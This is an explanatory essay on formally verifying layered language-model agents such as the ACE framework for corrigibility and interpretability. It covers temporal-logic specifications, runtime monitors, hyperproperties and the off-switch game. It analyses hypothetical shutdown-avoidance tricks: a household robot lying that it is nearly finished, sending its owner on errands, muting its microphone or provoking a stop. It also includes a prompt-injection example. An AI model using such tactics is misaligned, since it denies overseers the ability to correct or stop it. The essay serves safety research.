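# Can layered AI agents built to be interpretable and corrigible be formally verified in practice?

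## The claim about layered agents, and what formal verification is

An autonomous agent is a system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal with little step-by-step human direction. In most recent agents, the reasoning is done by a language model, a neural network trained on text that produces text. Such a network works by arithmetic on billions of numbers, and nobody can tell why it produced a particular plan just by reading those numbers. Some designers therefore divide the agent into layers with different functions, which pass instructions down and reports up. They claim that an agent built this way is interpretable, meaning that people can find out the true reasons for what it does. They also claim that it is corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction and shutdown by authorised people without resisting or steering them. Formal verification uses mathematical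 proof to check a system against a precise statement of what it must do. The designers expect it to help show that both claims are true.

Shapiro, Li and colleagues (2023) state this position most clearly in *Conceptual Framework for Autonomous Cognitive Entities*. Their design, the Autonomous Cognitive Entity (ACE), has six layers. They took the idea of layering from computer networking, where engineers separate the handling of cables and signals from the handling of web pages and email, and from computer security, where an intruder who gets past one barrier meets another.

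| Layer | Its job | What it receives | Where its output goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Aspirational | Moral judgement and overall mission | A read-only view of the other layers, by way of layer 2 | Layer 2 only |
| 2. Global Strategy | Fitting the mission to the surroundings | Missions and judgements from layer 1; news, sensor data | Layer 3 only |
| 3. Agent Model | Keeping track of the agent's abilities, limits and memories | Strategy from above; data on its own hardware and software | Layer 4 only |
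| 4. Executive Function | Planning tasks, resources, risks and tests of success | Mission, context and abilities from above | Layer 5 only |
| 5. Cognitive Control | Picking the next task and switching between tasks | The plan from layer 4; live data; success or failure reports from layer 6 | Tasks to layer 6, reports to layer 4 |
| 6. Task Prosecution | Moving the robot, sending the email | One task at a time | The outside world, and reports to layer 5 |

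The top layer works from a "constitution" written in ordinary English. It opens with three general imperatives (reduce suffering, increase prosperity, increase understanding), adds a document such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and may end with a mission statement for the particular agent. A language model uses this text to evaluate what the agent is doing.

### Why layers are supposed to help

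The argument for interpretability is that the layers communicate in natural language, so an engineer who wonders why the robot is vacuuming at midnight can read the task plan, the strategy behind it, and the mission behind that strategy. Shapiro and colleagues also prefer a written constitution to values trained into the network, partly because anyone can read it and partly because training can leave a network pursuing goals its trainers didn't intend.

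Layering alone does not make an agent interpretable. Roboticists have built layered machines since the 1980s, and *Autonomous Systems Architectures*, a chapter of Dennis and Fisher's textbook *Verifiable Autonomous Systems*, describes how hard their decisions can be to explain. In one well-known style, the higher layers insert signals into the wiring of the lower ones, which makes the reasons for a decision hard to isolate. Later designs that mixed logical and numerical components had much the same problem. The chapter recommends a decision-making component with explicit reasons, programmed as beliefs, goals and plans. ACE relies instead on readable messages between layers, so the claim depends entirely on those messages. They show what one layer sent to another, but inside each layer a language model turns one text into the next, and Shapiro and colleagues grant that the internal workings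 of such networks are not well understood. If layer 4 writes that the robot should tidy the kitchen because the clutter annoys the family, anyone can read the sentence, but layering cannot establish whether it gives the actual cause of the tidying.

The argument for corrigibility depends on the top layer, which watches the others and intervenes when they deviate. Shapiro and colleagues say that higher layers in ACE always have greater privilege than lower ones, unlike in the human brain, where fear or anger can override principle.

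The paper describes the top layer's privilege in two incompatible ways. In one diagram, the top layer can modify any other layer, but in the description of its outputs, it writes only to layer 2. Under the first version, this ethical layer could halt the wheels itself, whereas under the second its order to halt would go through five hand-offs, and each of the four intermediate layers could reinterpret it. The information reaching the top layer has a similar weakness, because the design sends only "significant" information upwards and something below has to decide what counts as significant.

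A more basic problem is that the corrector in this argument is part of the agent. Corrigibility concerns correction by people, though a machine that corrects its own deviations may still be useful. ACE's main physical example is Jeeves, a household robot that may decline its owner's orders when they conflict with its principles. The description of Jeeves includes no stop command and no route for one. A spoken "stop" might enter as sound at layer 2, as live data at layer 5, or as the answer to a question from layer 6, and the consequences would differ considerably.

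### From plan to practice

Shapiro and colleagues propose testing each layer of the design, the layers together, and the agent's performance on standard benchmarks such as Atari games and AI2-THOR, a set of simulated home interiors. Red teams would try to make the agent deviate from its principles, and users would report in surveys how transparent and trustworthy they found it. The plan also calls for formal verification to prove "key safety properties" and, more ambitiously, to supply mathematical proofs of alignment with human values. But they don't write out any property that could be proved. They say that model checking can validate alignment between principles and values, and cite a general textbook on model checking for this.

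Shapiro and colleagues also admit that the full design "has not been implemented yet" and that individual layers draw on existing research and industry practice. They posted the paper in October 2023 and last revised it that November. Little work seems to have followed. In the software catalogue Ecosyste.ms, the entry *ACE (Autonomous Cognitive Entities)* dates the last change to the project's public code to 17 March 2024 and marks the repository as archived. Meshkore's directory entry *ACE_Framework* (2026), refreshed in May 2026, still gives the same date. The project's introductory page, *ACE Framework*, lists likely uses, from game characters to domestic robots, but reports no results.

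Someone did build a demonstration. In an undated reply on the code-hosting site GitHub, *Using ACE Framework*, members of the team behind a program called AceAF wrote that ACE was impractical because it used so many tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write, and that providers bill for). They expected it to become interesting once language models got faster and cheaper, which has since happened. In the meantime, they recommended a much smaller setup, with a single checker between the language model and its memory that compares the agent's conduct with a code of ethics.

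There appears to be no published evaluation of a complete ACE agent, but work on the general idea has continued since the project ended. *Think Before You Act* (2026) presents and implements a different design, with four layers of governance rules. Before each step, the software looks up the rules that apply and inserts them into the agent's instructions. The agent then proceeds, corrects itself or escalates the matter. Tests on four scenarios showed that the mechanism runs. However, a language model still reads and applies the rules, and four scenarios provide very little evidence of how it would behave in others.

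### What formal verification establishes

Dennis and Fisher distinguish validation, which means checking that a product meets people's real needs, from verification, which means checking that it matches its specification. Engineers often verify by testing or simulation. Formal verification uses logic instead. The aim is either to show that the system satisfies the specification or to find an example of a run that violates it. Aircraft regulators often require formal verification, but Dennis and Fisher concede that it is difficult, time-consuming, and uncommon in the development of autonomous systems.

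Formal verification needs a formal model, a specification, and a proof. The formal model is a mathematical description of the system and its surroundings. The simplest kind, call it *M*, consists of a set of states, a starting state, and a list of which states can follow which. A run is any path through the states that begins at the starting state and takes only steps the list allows. The specification, φ, is a precise statement that each run either meets or breaks. The proof establishes *M* ⊨ φ ("*M* satisfies φ"), which means that every run of *M* meets φ, including runs that no tester would think of trying.

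A simple model of a household robot shows how this works. The robot is idle, working or off. Its owner can say "stop" at any time, and the software then records a stop request. When the robot is idle, it can switch off if a stop request has been recorded, or start a task if one is waiting. If both are possible, the program doesn't determine which happens first. The specification is that every stop request is followed by shutdown.

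| State | What can happen next |
|---|---|
| A: idle, no request | A task starts (B); the owner says stop (C) |
| B: working, no request | The task ends (A); the owner says stop (D) |
| C: idle, stop requested | The robot switches off (E); a waiting task starts (D) |
| D: working, stop requested | The task ends (C) |
| E: off, stop requested | Nothing |

Model checking is formal verification by automatic search through all the reachable states. The search starts at A and finds B and C. From these it finds D and E, and no further step leads to a new state, so the search is complete. (A sixth combination, off without a request, is unreachable because the robot only switches off when asked.) The search also finds a loop from C to D and back to C, so the program can follow the run A, B, D, C, D, C and so on for ever. In this run, the owner says "stop" while the robot is vacuuming the hall; the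 robot finishes the hall, goes idle, picks up the waiting task and vacuums the bedroom, and then the study. It has recorded the request but never acts on it. The model checker prints this run, so the programmer can see what to fix.

The obvious fix is to forbid starting any task once a request is on record, which removes the step from C to D. D then leads only to C, and C leads only to E. A second search confirms that every stop is followed by shutdown.

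That result holds for the formal model, which makes the easily overlooked assumption that tasks end. If the robot can get stuck under a sofa with its brushes turning, an accurate model also needs a step from D back to D, and the specification fails again. A more robust fix is to send the robot straight from D to E whenever there is a request, whatever it is doing. This is right for a vacuum cleaner but perhaps wrong for a robot carrying a pan of hot oil. If it is wrong, the fault is in the specification, and proving that the robot meets the specification won't reveal it.

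The other difficulty is the number of states. Adding twenty yes-or-no facts about the robot and the house would multiply it by up to 2²⁰, about a million, and model checkers rely on many methods to manage this growth. A written message of 100 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000, has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible forms, so nobody can search the states of an ACE agent one message at a time. A verifier would have to sort the messages into a few classes, such as "asks for shutdown" and "does not", and the proof would assume that the language model in each layer sorts them the same way.

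### Proving by argument, and checking during operation

Theorem proving replaces the search with a chain of logical steps, which a person or a program constructs and a computer can check. For the robot with the first repair, and with tasks that end, the proof takes only a few lines. Each state after a request is assigned a number: 2 for working, 1 for idle and 0 for off. Every possible step lowers the number by one until it reaches zero, so the robot is off within two steps. This argument does not depend on how many kinds of task there are, so it covers a robot with five tasks and also one with an unlimited supply, whose states a plain search could not exhaust. However, somebody has to think of the numbering, and for a realistic system an expert may need weeks to find the equivalent idea.

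Both methods are useful only if they are sound, meaning that they never report a proof when the formal model contains a run that violates the property. Sound methods may still give up without an answer, and some raise false alarms about violations that cannot occur. Soundness concerns only the method and the formal model. If the model describes a robot that never gets stuck, a sound tool's proof will be correct for that model but may not hold for a real robot, which can get stuck.

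A different approach checks the agent while it operates, without proving its design correct. A runtime monitor compares each proposed action with a specification and may block or replace the action. In the household robot, the monitor would sit between the software that picks tasks and the motors. It would record that the owner has said "stop" and block every later attempt to start a task. *Autonomous Systems Architectures* calls this arrangement a governor and traces one version to Ronald Arkin's 2008 proposal for military drones, in which a separate component blocks plans it classes as unethical before the aircraft carries them out.

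A monitor is appealing because it can be simple even when the agent is complex, and its designers don't need a formal model of the language model upstream. But it checks only the run in progress, and blocking a task from starting does not switch the robot off. It also cannot enforce the specification "Every stop request is followed by shutdown" as written, because shutdown might still come later, so the monitor can never detect a violation. It needs a deadline, say two seconds, and the ability to cut the robot's power when the deadline passes.

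### What testing can support

Most developers would test the robot by trying it out. If they said "stop" 3,000 times and it stopped every time, they would want to know what they could conclude from that.

Let *p* be the chance that the robot ignores a stop, and suppose that the trials are independent and all resemble the conditions of use. The chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the largest failure rate consistent with the clean record at 95% confidence, which is approximately −ln(0.05)/*n*, or about 3/*n*. So 3,000 clean runs support a failure rate below about one in a thousand. A thousand households that each say "stop" once a day could still see about one ignored stop every day. To support a rate below one in a million, the developers would need about three million clean runs.

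The condition about resemblance matters a great deal here. In the faulty robot above, the stop goes wrong only when another task is waiting. If the testers never queue a second task, no number of trials will reveal the fault. If a second task is waiting in one trial out of 2,000 on average, and the robot always starts it, they have about a 22% chance of getting through all 3,000 trials without a failure. The model checker found the same fault after visiting five states, and the fault's rarity made no difference.

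Testing can reveal failures that a proof misses. The 3,000 trials used the real robot, with its real microphone, in a room with a television on. If the language model sometimes interprets "stop" as part of a remark about the bus stop, the trials might reveal the error, but the five-state search cannot, because its formal model records a request every time the owner speaks.

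## Stating corrigibility and interpretability so that a tool can check them

A verifier can only prove a property that somebody has written down precisely, and Shapiro and colleagues use "corrigible" and "interpretable" as ordinary English words. Corrigibility has a more exact definition elsewhere. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, considered an agent with a shutdown button and proposed five conditions for its design. In plain terms, such an agent:

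1. shuts down when asked;
2. does not prevent the request;
3. does not cause the request;
4. builds only successors and helpers that also obey shutdown requests;
5. otherwise pursues its ordinary goal.

Soares and colleagues originally worded the conditions in terms of incentives, as restrictions on what an agent's utility function may reward. A utility function is a rule that gives every outcome a score, and the agents they studied maximise it. Suppose a cleaning robot can start work immediately, which is worth 10 points, with a 30% chance that its owner presses the button. It could instead send the owner on a pointless errand first, which lowers the value of the cleaning to 9 points and the chance of a press to 5%. If shutdown scores *c* points, the robot's expected score is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3*c* from working and 0.95 × 9 + 0.05*c* from the errand. The errand has the higher expected score whenever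 *c* is below 6.2, so a low score for shutdown breaks the second condition. A high score breaks the third. Suppose the robot can also play loud music until the owner loses patience, which lowers the value of the cleaning to 9 points but raises the chance of a press to 80%. The music then has a higher expected score than working whenever *c* is above 10.4.

A program could do this arithmetic for every action, given the scores and the probabilities. An ACE agent has neither, so a verifier would have to restate the conditions as facts about what the agent does. Soares and colleagues wanted an agent with no incentive to resist shutdown, and they thought it unwise to build one that has the incentive but lacks the means. If both agents always shut down, the restated conditions would not distinguish them.

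Shutdown is also a crude form of correction. The general definition in *Corrigibility* adds that the agent should not deceive its programmers and should repair broken safety measures, or at least report them. The philosopher Elliott Thornley shortens the list by merging the second and third conditions and leaving out the fourth.

### A formula for "shuts down when asked"

Temporal logic is a formal language for statements about order in time. It adds a few operators to ordinary logic: G *p* means that *p* holds now and at every later step, F *p* means that it holds now or at some later step, and F≤k *p* means that it holds within *k* steps. With one step per second and a limit of two seconds, the first condition becomes:

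G(stop → F≤2 off)

The formula means that whenever the owner says "stop", the robot is off within two steps. A tool can evaluate this on a trace, the recorded sequence of states and actions in one run. If the owner says "stop" at second 10 and the robot is off by second 12, it has obeyed that request. If it is still on at second 12, the formula is false, and nothing that happens later can change this. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 38 studies, defines safety properties for language-model agents in much the same way, as temporal-logic formulas about finite traces. On a finite trace, the formula also counts as false if the recording ends one second after the request with the robot still on, even though the robot had a second left.

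Researchers have also told language models to shut down and counted how often they comply, but such counts describe only the situations tried.

The formula has a serious weakness because it is an if-then statement, which is true whenever its first half is false. If the owner never says "stop", the formula holds however the robot behaves, which logicians call vacuous truth. A robot can therefore pass by keeping its owner from saying "stop", for example by sending the owner on a pointless errand or by claiming to be nearly finished when it has two hours of work left. The verifier would correctly report that the formula holds for this robot, just as it would for an obedient one.

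Part of the difficulty is deciding what "stop" stands for. If it means that the software has recorded a request, a robot with its microphone off satisfies the formula even while its owner shouts at it to stop. If it means that the owner has said the word, the same robot fails, as it should, but the formal model must then include the owner's voice and everything between it and the software. Even under this second definition, the cases of the errand and the false reassurance still satisfy the formula.

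A common safeguard is to check separately that a stop request remains possible. Computation tree logic, a temporal logic for branching futures, can express this as AG(on → EX stop), which means that from every reachable state in which the robot is on, at least one possible next step includes a stop request. This check would expose a design in which the robot can make a stop request impossible. But the five-state robot passes automatically, because its formal model lets the owner say "stop" at any time. The check also passes when the owner has just heard a soothing lie, because the owner can still say "stop", although they are much less likely to.

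### Properties that compare runs

The second and third conditions require the robot not to influence the request. A single trace is not enough to check this, because it records only what happened, and influence is the difference between that and what would have happened otherwise.

Suppose two evenings begin identically. On the first, Jeeves says that it is nearly finished, and the owner says nothing. On the second, Jeeves stays silent, and the owner says "stop". Neither trace alone shows anything wrong, because some owners never meant to say "stop" and others would say it whatever they heard. Only the two together show that the remark made the difference. A formula like the one above cannot state the condition because it is checked against one trace at a time. If it accepts each of these traces, it also accepts a robot that can produce both.

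Computer scientists call a property of a whole set of traces a hyperproperty, and they have designed logics that refer to several runs at once. In one of these, HyperLTL, the condition looks roughly like this:

∀π ∀π′: G(same circumstances in π and π′) → G(stop in π ↔ stop in π′)

For any two runs π and π′, if the circumstances outside the robot's control always match, the owner says "stop" at the same moments in both.

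A model checker can test this by running two copies of the formal model side by side, which squares the number of states. The five-state robot gives at most 25 pairs, but a million-state model can give a trillion. Other hyperproperties mix "every" with "some". One example is that for every run in which the robot speaks, there is some run in which it stays silent and the owner makes the same requests. In the worst case, each switch between "every" and "some" makes the search exponentially larger. A runtime monitor, which observes only the run in progress, cannot determine whether such properties hold.

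Even with unlimited computing power, the designers would need a formal model of the owner, and the result depends on how they write it. If the model lets the owner say "stop" at any moment for no reason, two runs can differ under the same circumstances, so every robot fails the check. The version that mixes "every" and "some" avoids this problem, but the lying robot passes because its owner could still have spoken. A more useful specification would compare the probability of a request after the remark with the probability without it. A tool can calculate with these probabilities, but someone has to estimate them by observing people.

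The formula is also too strict. If Jeeves cleans quickly and quietly, its owner has less reason to say "stop", so good work counts as influence. Soares and colleagues meet the same problem in their mathematics. They pick out actions that do worse on the ordinary goal than some alternative and also make a button press less likely. This description covers the pointless errand but not quiet cleaning. However, they accept that it is neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation. An agent might take extra trouble to make a new helper obey shutdown requests, which would fit the description even if it reassured the programmers honestly. The description would also miss a lie that didn't set back the agent's ordinary goal.

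Designers could instead list the forbidden acts, such as switching off the microphone. A tool can easily check that the robot never does anything on the list, but the proof covers only the tricks the designers anticipated. Soares and colleagues object to penalties for deception on similar grounds, because an agent with a reason to deceive would look for methods that fall outside the definition of deception.

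### Successors, goals and approximations

A designer who wants formulas for the whole list has to accept approximations.

| Condition | A version that a tool can check | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Shuts down when asked | G(stop → F≤2 off) | Owners who never ask |
| Does not prevent or cause the request | The comparison of pairs of runs | How real owners respond to the robot |
| Builds only successors that comply | G(stop → F≤2 (off ∧ all registered helpers off)) | Helpers missing from the register |
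| Otherwise pursues its goal | G(task → F(done ∨ stop)) | How well it does the task |
| Repairs or reports a broken button | G(broken → F≤60 (repaired ∨ reported)) | Faults that the formal model doesn't include |

The condition on successors is difficult because it concerns programs that don't exist yet, such as a script Jeeves might write to run the washing machine or a second agent it might start to compare plumbers' prices. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proves that no algorithm can decide, for every agent that an attacker has modified, whether it will ever violate corrigibility. The proof relies on the undecidability of the halting problem, which means that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether it eventually finishes. Nayebi also shows that checks over a limited number of steps remain feasible. In practice, a designer could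 allow Jeeves to start helpers only from a few verified templates.

Without the fifth condition, a robot that never switches on would satisfy the other four. Checking that an agent "maximises its ordinary goal" means comparing the actual run with every other run the agent could have chosen, so a single trace is not enough. The version in the table only requires Jeeves to finish each task eventually unless a request intervenes. Soares and colleagues also note that this condition conflicts with the one on successors, because making helpers obedient takes time and effort away from the goal. It is unclear how much an agent should spend on it. "At all costs" would be a bad answer, because the agent might use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could shut down.

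### When Jeeves declines an order

Jeeves's mission statement tells it to serve its owner obediently, but its principles take priority, and Shapiro and colleagues don't specify whether "stop" counts as an order that it may decline. If it does, the robot has two specifications:

Obedience: G(stop → F≤2 off)

Authority: G(forbidden(*a*) → ¬*a*), for every action *a*, including being off

Suppose Jeeves is helping the owner's father out of the bath. The owner, in the next room, hears a thump and calls "stop". For the next five seconds, the top layer judges that switching off would let the father fall. Obedience requires the robot to be off at some point within two seconds, while authority requires it to stay on for all five. No run can do both, so if the formal model includes this situation, a correct proof of either specification refutes the other. A verifier could prove both only if the top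 layer in the formal model never forbids shutdown throughout the two seconds after a request, and that model would leave out the case where the conflict matters.

The designers have to choose whether "stop" always wins or the top layer can veto it. If "stop" always wins, Jeeves drops the father. If the top layer has a veto, the obedience requirement weakens to G((stop ∧ ¬forbidden(off)) → F≤2 off), and the language model in the top layer decides whether the rule ever applies. This formula can again be vacuously true, because a top layer that forbids every shutdown would satisfy it.

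It seems better to let the top layer influence how Jeeves stops but not whether it does. Once asked to stop, the robot could take only actions from a short list, such as lowering a person gently or setting down a pan, and would have to be off within perhaps thirty seconds. People would make the ethical decision in advance, when they choose the list and the time limit. They could still choose wrongly, for example if lowering the father safely takes forty seconds.

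Soares and colleagues describe the same difficulty on a larger scale. If an agent is constructing a building when the shutdown signal arrives, freezing its heavy machinery could endanger people nearby. Dismantling everything it has started could keep parts of the agent running for days. They conclude that defining "shut down" is a hard problem in itself.

Nayebi proves that corrigibility and benefit to people are logically independent, so Jeeves could meet the conditions for corrigibility and still do harm, or break them and do good. A definition by Carey and Everitt, which Nayebi restates, covers the person as well as the machine. It requires the machine to shut down when told, the person to tell it to whenever stopping has the better expected result, and immediate shutdown to do no harm on average. Together these requirements guarantee that people don't lose out on average, but a verifier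 can check only the first by examining the machine.

### What "interpretable" could mean

Interpretability has no equally established list of conditions. Kumar and Jha (2026), in *The Missing Layer*, write that people who oversee an agent need "structured, queryable, faithful traces". A tool can check whether records are structured and searchable. For an ACE robot, a specification could require every motor command to carry the number of a task that layer 5 issued earlier, and every task to point to a plan from layer 4. A model checker could prove this about the software that passes the messages. An engineer could then always trace the midnight vacuuming back to a sentence about clutter, but the proof would not show that the sentence is true.

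People who can read an agent's records still need to know what to look for. Kumar and Jha give an invented example of an assistant that drafts client briefings at a financial firm. An attacker hides an instruction in a news article, the assistant follows it and recommends that the client wire money, and a busy manager sends the draft. The assistant's reasoning is clear in the logs, but the firm had no written rule, enforceable by a program, that news may inform a summary but may not lead to recommended actions.

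A stronger requirement is faithfulness: the explanation must give the real cause of the action. Comparing runs makes this requirement exact. Suppose Jeeves tidies the kitchen and writes that the clutter annoys the family. If the explanation is faithful, Jeeves should leave the kitchen alone in a run where the family doesn't mind clutter and everything else is the same. It should still tidy in runs that differ only in details it didn't mention, such as the colour of the walls.

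Designers have to decide which changes matter before a tool can apply either test. If guests were also on their way and either reason would have been enough for Jeeves to tidy, removing the annoyance would change nothing. The first test would then reject an explanation that was at least partly true. Almost any explanation fails the second test if every unmentioned detail counts, because Jeeves would not have tidied with a flat battery.

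How much a tool can check depends on the agent. A belief-desire-intention agent, which runs on explicit beliefs, goals and plans, chooses each plan by a rule that a program can read, so a tool can compare the explanation with the rule. For a language model, the same definition covers far too many possible texts to test them all, so researchers measure faithfulness on samples.

Under a more practical definition, the messages are interpretable if people can use them to predict what the agent will do. Researchers could show participants what Jeeves wrote, describe new situations, and ask how it will act. If these participants predict better than others who saw no messages, the messages are useful. Because the result depends on the participants as well as the robot, it requires an experiment and can't be proved from the software alone. A false explanation can also pass this test. Suppose Jeeves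 says it tidies because the kitchen is cluttered, but it actually tidies at seven every evening. If the kitchen is always cluttered at seven, people who believe the explanation will predict correctly until the family eats out and leaves the kitchen clean.

### From English to formulas

Once the designers know what they want, somebody has to write the formulas. Suppose the owner says: "When I tell you to stop, switch off within two seconds, unless you're holding something hot." A natural translation is:

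G((stop ∧ ¬hot) → F≤2 off)

The formula is well formed, and a robot can satisfy it. But if the owner says "stop" while Jeeves is holding a hot pan, the formula never requires Jeeves to switch off, even after it has put the pan down. The owner probably meant the two seconds to start when Jeeves puts the pan down.

Language models can write such formulas for people who don't know logic. Dantas and colleagues find that the output usually has the right form but often the wrong meaning, which they call the translation problem. They regard specification as the bottleneck in making language-model agents safe, largely because of results from one benchmark.

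That benchmark, *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), tests how well language models translate English descriptions into the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which programmers use to give planning software a starting situation and a goal. The tasks involve stacking blocks, moving balls between rooms and painting floor tiles. One task can have many correct PDDL descriptions, so comparing the text with a reference answer would not work. The researchers converted the model's description and the reference into graphs of objects and relations, added the facts that the goal implied, and checked whether the graphs matched.

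GPT-4o, without extra training for the task, produced planning problems that were well formed in 96.1% of cases and solvable in 94.4%, but only 24.8% had the right meaning. Gemma 2 27B had the best result, 34.2%, after further training on examples.

These results date from July 2024, with a revision in February 2025, so they are not a reliable measure of current language models. They may also exaggerate the misunderstanding, because many errors came from adding object types that the supplied vocabulary didn't contain, and scores rose considerably when Zuo and colleagues ignored types. The benchmark tests planning problems, but Dantas and colleagues use it as evidence about safety specifications. They give seven of their nine main claims the lowest rating for certainty.

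Newer language models do much better on at least one narrow task. In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026), six models translated goals that video-game testers had written in informal English. All six translated more than 92% correctly, and Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 96%. However, they only had to translate goals, whereas Planetarium also requires the starting situation. All three researchers work for a company, Filuta AI, and the tests cover a single field.

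A well-formed translation can still have the wrong meaning. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4.1 mini up to three attempts at translating tasks from Planetarium and other collections. After each attempt, software checked the form and vocabulary, a planner looked for a solution, and the language model compared the result with the English text. Translations that passed every check still often differed from the reference version. Extra runs with GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 showed the same pattern, especially in PDDL 2.1, which includes durations and quantities. A rule about switching off within two seconds also involves a duration. Some of the differences may be harmless, because for many tasks the researchers could compare only structure, and translations with the same meaning can be structured differently.

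Planetarium also supplies the list of possible actions and facts in advance, a limitation that *PDDLCoder* (2026) notes. For a household robot, someone would first have to define "hot", "holding" and "off". Kumar and Jha argue that people who know the field should be able to write specifications themselves, and that tools should turn these into formal ones.

An owner who can't read the formula can still help to test it. A program could generate short traces that the formula accepts and describe them in English. For example, the owner says "stop" while the robot is holding a hot pan, and the robot puts the pan down after five seconds, then vacuums the hall for an hour. If the owner objects, the formula is wrong. Finding the mistake this way wastes much less work than finding it after the proof, but it only works if the program happens to generate a trace that reveals the mistake.

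## A design whose corrigibility is proved on paper

Some researchers try to prove that an agent will be corrigible before anyone builds it, instead of checking formulas like these against an existing design. They look for a utility function under which the agent does best by accepting shutdown. Nayebi attempts such a proof in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*. The proof works for a single decision, under strong assumptions. For a series of decisions, its conditions are so strict that it guarantees almost nothing.

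### The off-switch game

The proof concerns a version of the off-switch game, which Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues introduced in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). A robot is considering an action and moves first. It can act immediately, before the human can switch it off; switch itself off; or wait. If it waits, the human either lets it act or switches it off.

Suppose Jeeves is thinking of throwing out some old newspapers. It believes there is a 60% chance that its owner would be glad, which is worth 10 points, and a 40% chance that the owner is keeping them for a reason, in which case throwing them out is worth −12. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 = 1.2, and switching itself off is worth 0. If Jeeves waits for the owner's decision, an owner who knows what they want will approve in the first case and refuse in the second, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6.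 More generally, if *U* is the unknown value of the action, waiting for an owner who never errs is worth E[max(*U*, 0)]. This is never less than max(E[*U*], 0), the value of the better choice between acting at once and switching off.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the robot has an incentive to let itself be switched off if it is uncertain about what the human wants and the human is somewhat rational. Both assumptions matter. If the owner gives the wrong answer with probability *q*, waiting is worth 6 − 10.8*q*, so Jeeves should wait only if *q* is below about 44%. If Jeeves is 95% sure that the owner would be glad, the limit falls to about 6%. A robot that is completely sure of what the human wants has no reason to wait for anyone who makes mistakes. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the resulting trade-off, in which too much certainty weakens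 the robot's incentive to defer and too little makes it too inefficient to be useful.

Other researchers tried to directly remove the agent's incentive to resist. When someone presses the button, Armstrong's utility indifference (2010) gives the agent the score it would have expected without the press. The cleaning robot described earlier would then score 10 for working and 9 for either trick, whatever the chance of a press. Safe interruptibility (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) is meant to keep a learning agent from learning to avoid interruptions. Nayebi objects that these methods don't make an agent honest or ensure that the agents it builds are also corrigible. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) constructs a safety layer for utility-maximising agents and proves that it works in a large set of "non-hostile universes". In a hostile universe, other forces may be strong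 enough to break it.

### Five utilities in order of priority

The robot in Nayebi's design gets points for waiting, so it doesn't need to be uncertain about anything in order to wait. It maximises a weighted sum of five utilities. The weights in this table are an example that meets Nayebi's conditions.

| Utility | How it scores the robot | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting for approval, −1 for acting without it or switching itself off | 7 |
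| Access to the switch | Minus the change in the predicted chance that the off switch works | 5 |
| Truthfulness | +1 if everything it says is true, −1 otherwise | 4 |
| Low impact | Minus the average change in how achievable a list of other goals is | 3 |
| Task | Usefulness, from −*B* to *B* | 1 |

Nayebi calls this order lexicographic, after the way a dictionary orders words: a later letter matters only if the earlier ones are the same. A weighted sum has this effect only if the gaps between the weights are large enough. Writing α₁ to α₅ for the weights, Nayebi requires:

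α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + *B*α₅

α₃ > α₄/2 + *B*α₅

α₄ > 2*B*α₅ / |*c*|

Here *c* (Nayebi's *c*_min) has to be the mildest nonzero penalty the low-impact utility gives. With *B* = 1 and *c* = −1, the example satisfies all three conditions, since 7 > 6.5, 4 > 2.5 and 3 > 2.

Setting *c* to −1 is the easiest case because every impact then counts in full. If the mildest penalty is −0.1, α₄ has to exceed 20, and the weights above it have to rise too. Weights of 48, 32, 31, 30 and 1 would work, but the total score would then span 222 points instead of 32, so an error of a given size in the learned score would be a much smaller fraction of that range. In the February 2026 version of the paper, Nayebi suggests rounding penalties up to fixed steps, or ignoring impacts below a threshold, so that *c* cannot get too close to zero.

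The published version also corrects a definition. In the original version of July 2025, the second utility could never detect a broken switch. Nayebi defined "off" as any state that a shutdown command leads to, and counted the switch as working if a shutdown command leads to an "off" state. If someone cuts the wire, the robot keeps running after the command, but this definition still counts the robot as "off" and the switch as working. The published version instead gives the robot an explicit on-or-off status. It also changes the impact penalty, which originally compared the result of the robot's action with an unchanged world, so Jeeves could lose points because someone else moved the furniture. The penalty now compares that result with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing.

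### One decision, with numbers

Under the single-step theorem, a robot maximising this score will always wait for approval, preserve access to the switch, tell the truth and choose the option with the least impact. It pursues its task only after meeting these requirements. The proof compares the lowest score the robot can get by complying with the highest it can get by breaking a rule.

| Choice | Lowest score if it complies | Highest score if it doesn't | Margin |
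|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting, or acting unasked | 7 − 4 − 3 − 1 = −1 | −7 + 4 + 1 = −2 | 1 |
| Telling the truth, or lying | 7 + 4 − 3 − 1 = 7 | 7 − 4 + 1 = 4 | 3 |
| No impact, or some impact | 7 + 4 − 1 = 10 | 7 + 4 − 3 + 1 = 9 | 1 |

In the first row, a robot that waits but lies, causes the maximum impact and fails at its task scores higher than one that acts without asking but does everything else perfectly. This holds whatever the robot believes about its owner, which is an improvement on the original game.

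The weight of 5 for access to the switch doesn't appear in the table because the proof assumes that waiting leaves the switch intact. But the robot is waiting for permission to act, and the approved action could damage the switch. For example, if the owner lets Jeeves drill a hole for a shelf, the drill may cut through the switch's cable.

A real robot would have to learn its utilities from data, and its planning would be imperfect, so Nayebi also bounds the chance of failure. Let the model error be the largest difference between the learned score and the true one, and let the planner error be the amount by which the robot's choices fall short of the best achievable expected score. The chance that the robot acts unasked, lies or causes avoidable impact is at most

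(1/1 + 1/3 + 1/1) × (planner error + 4 × model error),

where the fractions are the inverses of the three margins. If both errors are 0.01, the bound is 2.33 × 0.05, or about 12%. That is a high failure rate for such small errors on a scale that runs from −20 to 12.

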